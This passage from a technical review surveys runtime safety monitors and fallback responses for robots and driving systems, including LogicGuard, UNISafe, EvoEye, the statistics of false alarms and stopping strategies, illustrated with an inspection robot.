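*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) checks the planning stage. One language model proposes each action, and a program tests it against a list of rules. A second language model reviews completed runs and writes new rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They have the form

G(condition ⇒ X(action allowed or forbidden))

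where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". For the inspection robot, a rule could forbid entering the side corridor whenever the corridor is closed. The rule works only if "side corridor closed" is one of the facts the software tracks and its current value is correct.

On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. The household comparison probably overstates the effect of the rules. The second model reviewed failed tasks for up to two rounds and the planner then retried them, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

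Gokhale and colleagues also have the software delete a rule once the planner has tried to break it a set number of times, so that an overly strict rule can't block a task forever. This is reasonable for rules about efficiency but would be dangerous for safety rules, because a planner stuck in a loop could cause a correct rule to be deleted by repeatedly attempting the forbidden action.

### Safety filters that allow for their own errors

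A barrier function needs a formula for danger, which is hard to write for a toppling stack of blocks. Learned safety filters instead use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. From these predictions they learn a value V, which measures how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter allows the planned action if V in the predicted next state is above a small margin, and otherwise switches to a learned fallback.

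The world model may be wrong, particularly in situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore train several networks to make the same prediction and treat strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. They call the filter UNISafe. Its main simulated test was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

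| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode about 38% of the planned actions. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system.

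Several networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in UNISafe still agreed with each other, and the car crashed.

Their own filter adds an effect check. At each step it measures the distance between the predicted state ẑ and the state z inferred from the new camera image:

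e = |z − ẑ|

The filter then allows for the next prediction being off by an amount based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V within that range. In the slippery zone, the prediction error e rose sharply and the filter steered away in time.

The experimenters replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and counted how many failing runs each filter rescued. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the best alternative. In a simulated task with a globe and a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate after conditions changed, but it often stalled the robot.

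The experiments are much better evidence for Cao and Bansal's filter than the theorem behind it, which gives only a weak guarantee at the settings they used on the real arm. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the theorem guarantees with 75% confidence that the prediction error exceeds the allowance in at most 62% of steps.

### Reading the messages between stages

The tests with unfamiliar boxes showed that an unusual input doesn't always lead to failure. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should therefore study how unfamiliar data affect the competence of the whole robot rather than of one learned part in isolation.

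*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) comes closest to doing this with a running monitor. The monitor reads the messages from perception, motion prediction, planning and control in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It uses the last quarter of a second of messages to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds.

They also tested a detector that reads the same messages but only flags unusual patterns. In simulated highway driving, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the monitor trained on collisions. At an intersection without protected turns, the figures were 0.71 and 0.92. Unusual messages were a poor sign of danger, even when the detector read messages from all the stages.

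Reading messages from every stage, rather than from perception alone, raised the monitor's F1 score only slightly, from 28.3% to 30.1% on the highway and from 62.0% to 67.8% at the intersection. This is the most direct evidence on what monitoring the whole chain adds, although it comes from one driving system with no long-term memory.

#### False alarms add up over a run

Cheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of safe moments would raise an alarm, but a run contains hundreds of moments. On the highway, the monitor flagged all 25 runs that ended in a collision, but its reported precision of 37.3% means that it also flagged 42 of the 50 safe runs.

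The median warning came 4.2 seconds before a highway collision and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection. But in the training data, only the last three seconds before a collision were labelled dangerous, so at least half of the highway warnings began at moments labelled safe. Some may have caught real danger early, and others may have been false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

### Which stages the examples cover

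| System | What it checks | What happens after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | perception output passed to control | controller assumes the riskiest state |
| Gokhale and colleagues | planned actions | planner chooses again |
| Seo and colleagues | predicted result of the next action | learned fallback takes over |
| Cao and Bansal | predicted and observed states, next action | learned fallback takes over |
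| Cheng and colleagues | perception, motion prediction, planning and control | not tested |

Unlike MemoGuard, these systems don't check retrieved memories. Only one of them reads messages from perception, planning and control together, and it does not trigger any response.

Separate scores for each stage can't fill this gap. *AGENTSAFE*, a benchmark by Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), scores perception by the share of relevant objects the agent identifies, planning by how often it refuses or produces a valid plan, and action by how often it carries out the instruction in the simulator. These scores help locate a weak stage. But if perception and planning are each right in 80% of runs, both could be right in 60% to 80% of them. To find out whether bad perception leads to bad plans, the experimenters would have to match the perception and planning scores for each run.

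### The inspection robot's log

On the inspection robot's trip home, a chain monitor would have several chances to step in before the charge falls below the 45% needed for the detour:

| Charge | Entries in the log | Check that could raise an alarm | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, at the gauge | "side corridor open", from a note 21 days old | age limit on route notes | how often routes change |
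| 60%, at the barrier | camera: obstacle; memory: open | comparison of perception with memory | whether the obstacle blocks the full width and will stay |
| 54%, after one attempt | predicted position: past the barrier; observed: in front of it | effect check | the position predicted before the attempt |
| 48%, after two attempts | one more attempt would leave 42% | look-ahead at the charge | the cost of an attempt and of the detour, and the reserve |

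The age limit could raise an alarm first, before the robot has lost any charge, but it would also be wrong most often. If 95% of notes that old are still correct, 19 out of 20 alarms are false. That is acceptable if the robot responds by looking down the corridor before it relies on the note. Taking the detour every time would be wasteful, because it uses 20 more percentage points of charge.

The effect check has to use positions because the robot's written record lists each failed attempt as a short delay. A check that reads only this record could miss the problem.

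The look-ahead is the last useful check, because the planner's rule excludes the detour at 42%. A filter that limits speed and distance would not raise an alarm, since backing away from a barrier at walking pace is physically safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated driving, where conventional safety monitors missed faulty high-level commands because each movement was safe. A monitor that predicted whether each command would leave the mission feasible improved mission success.

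### Combining several alarms

Suppose the robot has five monitors, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. If they are independent and any one of them can interrupt the robot, the combined rate is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A company whose robots complete 100 runs an hour would get about five false alarms an hour. If each takes an operator ten minutes to resolve, false alarms would take up about 50 minutes of operator time every hour.

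Requiring at least two of the five monitors to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.1% of runs but miss more failures. If each monitor independently detects 80% of failures, the share missed would rise from about 0.03% (0.2⁵, the chance that all five miss a failure) to about 0.7% (the chance that fewer than two detect it).

These figures are far too optimistic if the monitors share a camera. Suppose a camera fault causes 5% of all failures and hides them from every monitor. The five monitors then miss at least 5% of failures, more than 150 times the miss rate for independent monitors. Adding a sixth monitor that uses the same camera would hardly help.

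Shared causes lower the combined false-alarm rate. If one blurred image sets off all five monitors, the robot stops once instead of five times. A low combined rate can therefore be a sign that the monitors aren't independent.

### Whether the alarm leaves enough time

An alarm can prevent harm only if the robot still has enough time to choose and complete a response. Suppose the inspection robot is walking at 1.5 m/s towards a staircase three metres away, and it can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.56 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about 1.6 seconds.

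If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes immediately, it stops more than two metres from the edge. If it first spends 1.5 seconds taking and analysing another image, it starts braking 0.1 seconds too late and goes over the edge at about 0.7 m/s.

The robot can solve this problem by slowing down first. If it brakes to 0.5 m/s as soon as the alarm sounds, it has 2.2 metres left once it reaches that speed, or 4.4 seconds. That is enough time to take another image and, if necessary, stop completely.

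A robot that carries soup needs an earlier alarm than one that carries a sponge, because it takes longer to stop safely. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed arm accounted for the movement of a liquid when it stopped. This reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees but lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds.

### Comparing the responses

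| Response | Useful when | Makes matters worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | the robot needs time to check something | following traffic can't slow down, or the robot needs speed to stay balanced |
| Look again | the first image was blurred or partly blocked | the camera is faulty, or a better view means moving closer to the hazard |
| Discard a memory | it contradicts a reliable observation | it warns of a hazard the sensors can't detect |
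| Replan | the planner has new information | the false belief remains, or planning uses up the time left |
| Use a simpler controller | the planner is unreliable but the state estimate is sound | the controller uses the same wrong estimate |
| Ask a person | the robot can wait safely | harm would come before the answer |
| Stop | the stopped state is safe | the robot would fall, drop its load or block an exit |

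#### Recovering without help

Waiting is easy but often doesn't solve the problem. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot reaching for a door handle could wait for four to five seconds or return to a starting position from which its policy had worked before. Waiting was usually not enough, and returning succeeded much more often. Blurred images also caused false alarms, so the robot sometimes started a recovery it didn't need.

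A fallback can also leave the robot in a situation its normal policy can't handle. Cao and Bansal found that more runs went unfinished with their filter when conditions changed, and they explain that the normal policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and continuing the task. When the inspection robot backs away from the barrier, it only removes the immediate hazard. It also needs a different route to continue safely.

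Automatic recovery should have a limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that repeated attempts add wear, delay and contact with objects, and recommends resuming only once the original problem is resolved. At the barrier, two attempts would be a reasonable limit.

#### Asking a person

A remote operator can recognise things the robot's software can't, such as a sign on the builders' barrier. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design for driverless cars in which onboard monitors alert a control centre and transfer control to a person when the car can't resolve a problem itself. But after the San Francisco collision, Cruise's remote staff took up to about five seconds to connect, longer than either of the median warning times in Cheng and colleagues' tests. A robot that needs help therefore has to reach a state where it can wait safely.

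#### Stopping

According to *Physical AI*, an international standard for machinery defines three types of stop: an immediate power cut, a controlled stop followed by a power cut, and a controlled stop with the power left on. A power cut may be right for a saw, but a legged robot that loses power or freezes in mid-stride may fall.

A humanoid robot therefore needs to predict whether it can stop safely before it tries. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. In simulated tests, it identified 96.2% of the stops that would have failed, whereas a monitor trained to recognise falls identified 39.1%. Another monitor, which estimated the risk of falling if the robot kept walking, had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.985 for the monitors that estimated the risk of stopping. After it was retrained on the results of actual stops, it performed about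 as well as one of the stopping-risk monitors. A monitor that triggers a fallback should therefore predict what will happen under the fallback as well as under the normal plan.

Holding still can also be worse than moving away. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four responses for a robot working near battery terminals. Task success was 28 to 30 percentage points lower when the robot held still than when it retreated, and holding still was not measurably safer. The other two responses, which changed the planned movement as little as possible, produced more hazards than retreating did.

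#### An order for the responses

Some robots are designed to try safe responses in a fixed order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first tries to stop, then to return to a recent safe state, then to replan, and finally to get help from a person. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions only by constantly stopping isn't useful.

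Stopping first suits a robot that can always brake safely. On an open floor, the inspection robot would do better to slow down, look again, remove or correct the false note, and then replan. If it still has no safe route, it should stop clear of the fire exit and ask for help. It should stop first if it is close to the stairs.

### Simple safeguards or learned monitors

A simple safeguard, such as a speed limit, a contact sensor or Cruise's wheel-slip monitor, works without understanding of the scene. Engineers can test it thoroughly, and it can run on its own sensor and processor. Simple checks are also common in practice. In a survey question with 34 respondents, reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), the most common way to monitor a running system was to check that values stayed within range (29%). Checking that actions had their intended effects was less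 common (16%).

A simple safeguard can protect only against hazards it can measure, so it misses dangers such as hot pans and toppling blocks. Learned monitors can cover such cases, and Seo and colleagues showed that these monitors can prevent many failures. However, they often depend on the same cameras and similar training data as the policy they monitor, so both may fail in the same situation.

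It is probably best to use both a learned monitor and a simple safeguard, with different powers. A learned monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if it only makes the robot slow down or look again. A simple safeguard with its own sensor can be allowed to override the motors, if its action is safe in the robot's current state.

Two safeguards that rely on the same input aren't independent, even if they run as separate programs. If a learned monitor and a distance filter both use the same camera's estimate of where the wall is, a wrong estimate makes both fail. A bumper switch or a separate distance sensor would add more protection than a second neural network that analyses the same images.

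### What no study measures from start to finish

*RoboMonitor* (2026) measures more of the process than most studies by counting both detections and recoveries. In 40 trials on a real robot that packed reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The robot completed 35 trials and never started a recovery without cause, but with so few trials, the true rate of needless recoveries could still be about 7%. The experiment measured task failure and used recoveries that engineers had defined in advance, so it doesn't show how well the system would handle an unexpected danger.

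No study described here traces an error of known size from perception, through memory and planning, to the motors of a real robot, and then measures whether a chain monitor catches it in time and whether the response prevents harm. Feng and colleagues propose injecting faults and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes, which would cover part of such a test. A full test would also have to count the harm the fallback causes and compare the chain monitor with a few simple safeguards on the same robot.

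Testing a monitor by waiting for natural accidents would take too long. If a monitor halved the rate of dangerous runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, an experiment would need roughly 47,000 runs with the monitor and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injecting faults makes failures frequent enough to study, but the result depends on whether those faults resemble the ones a working robot will meet.
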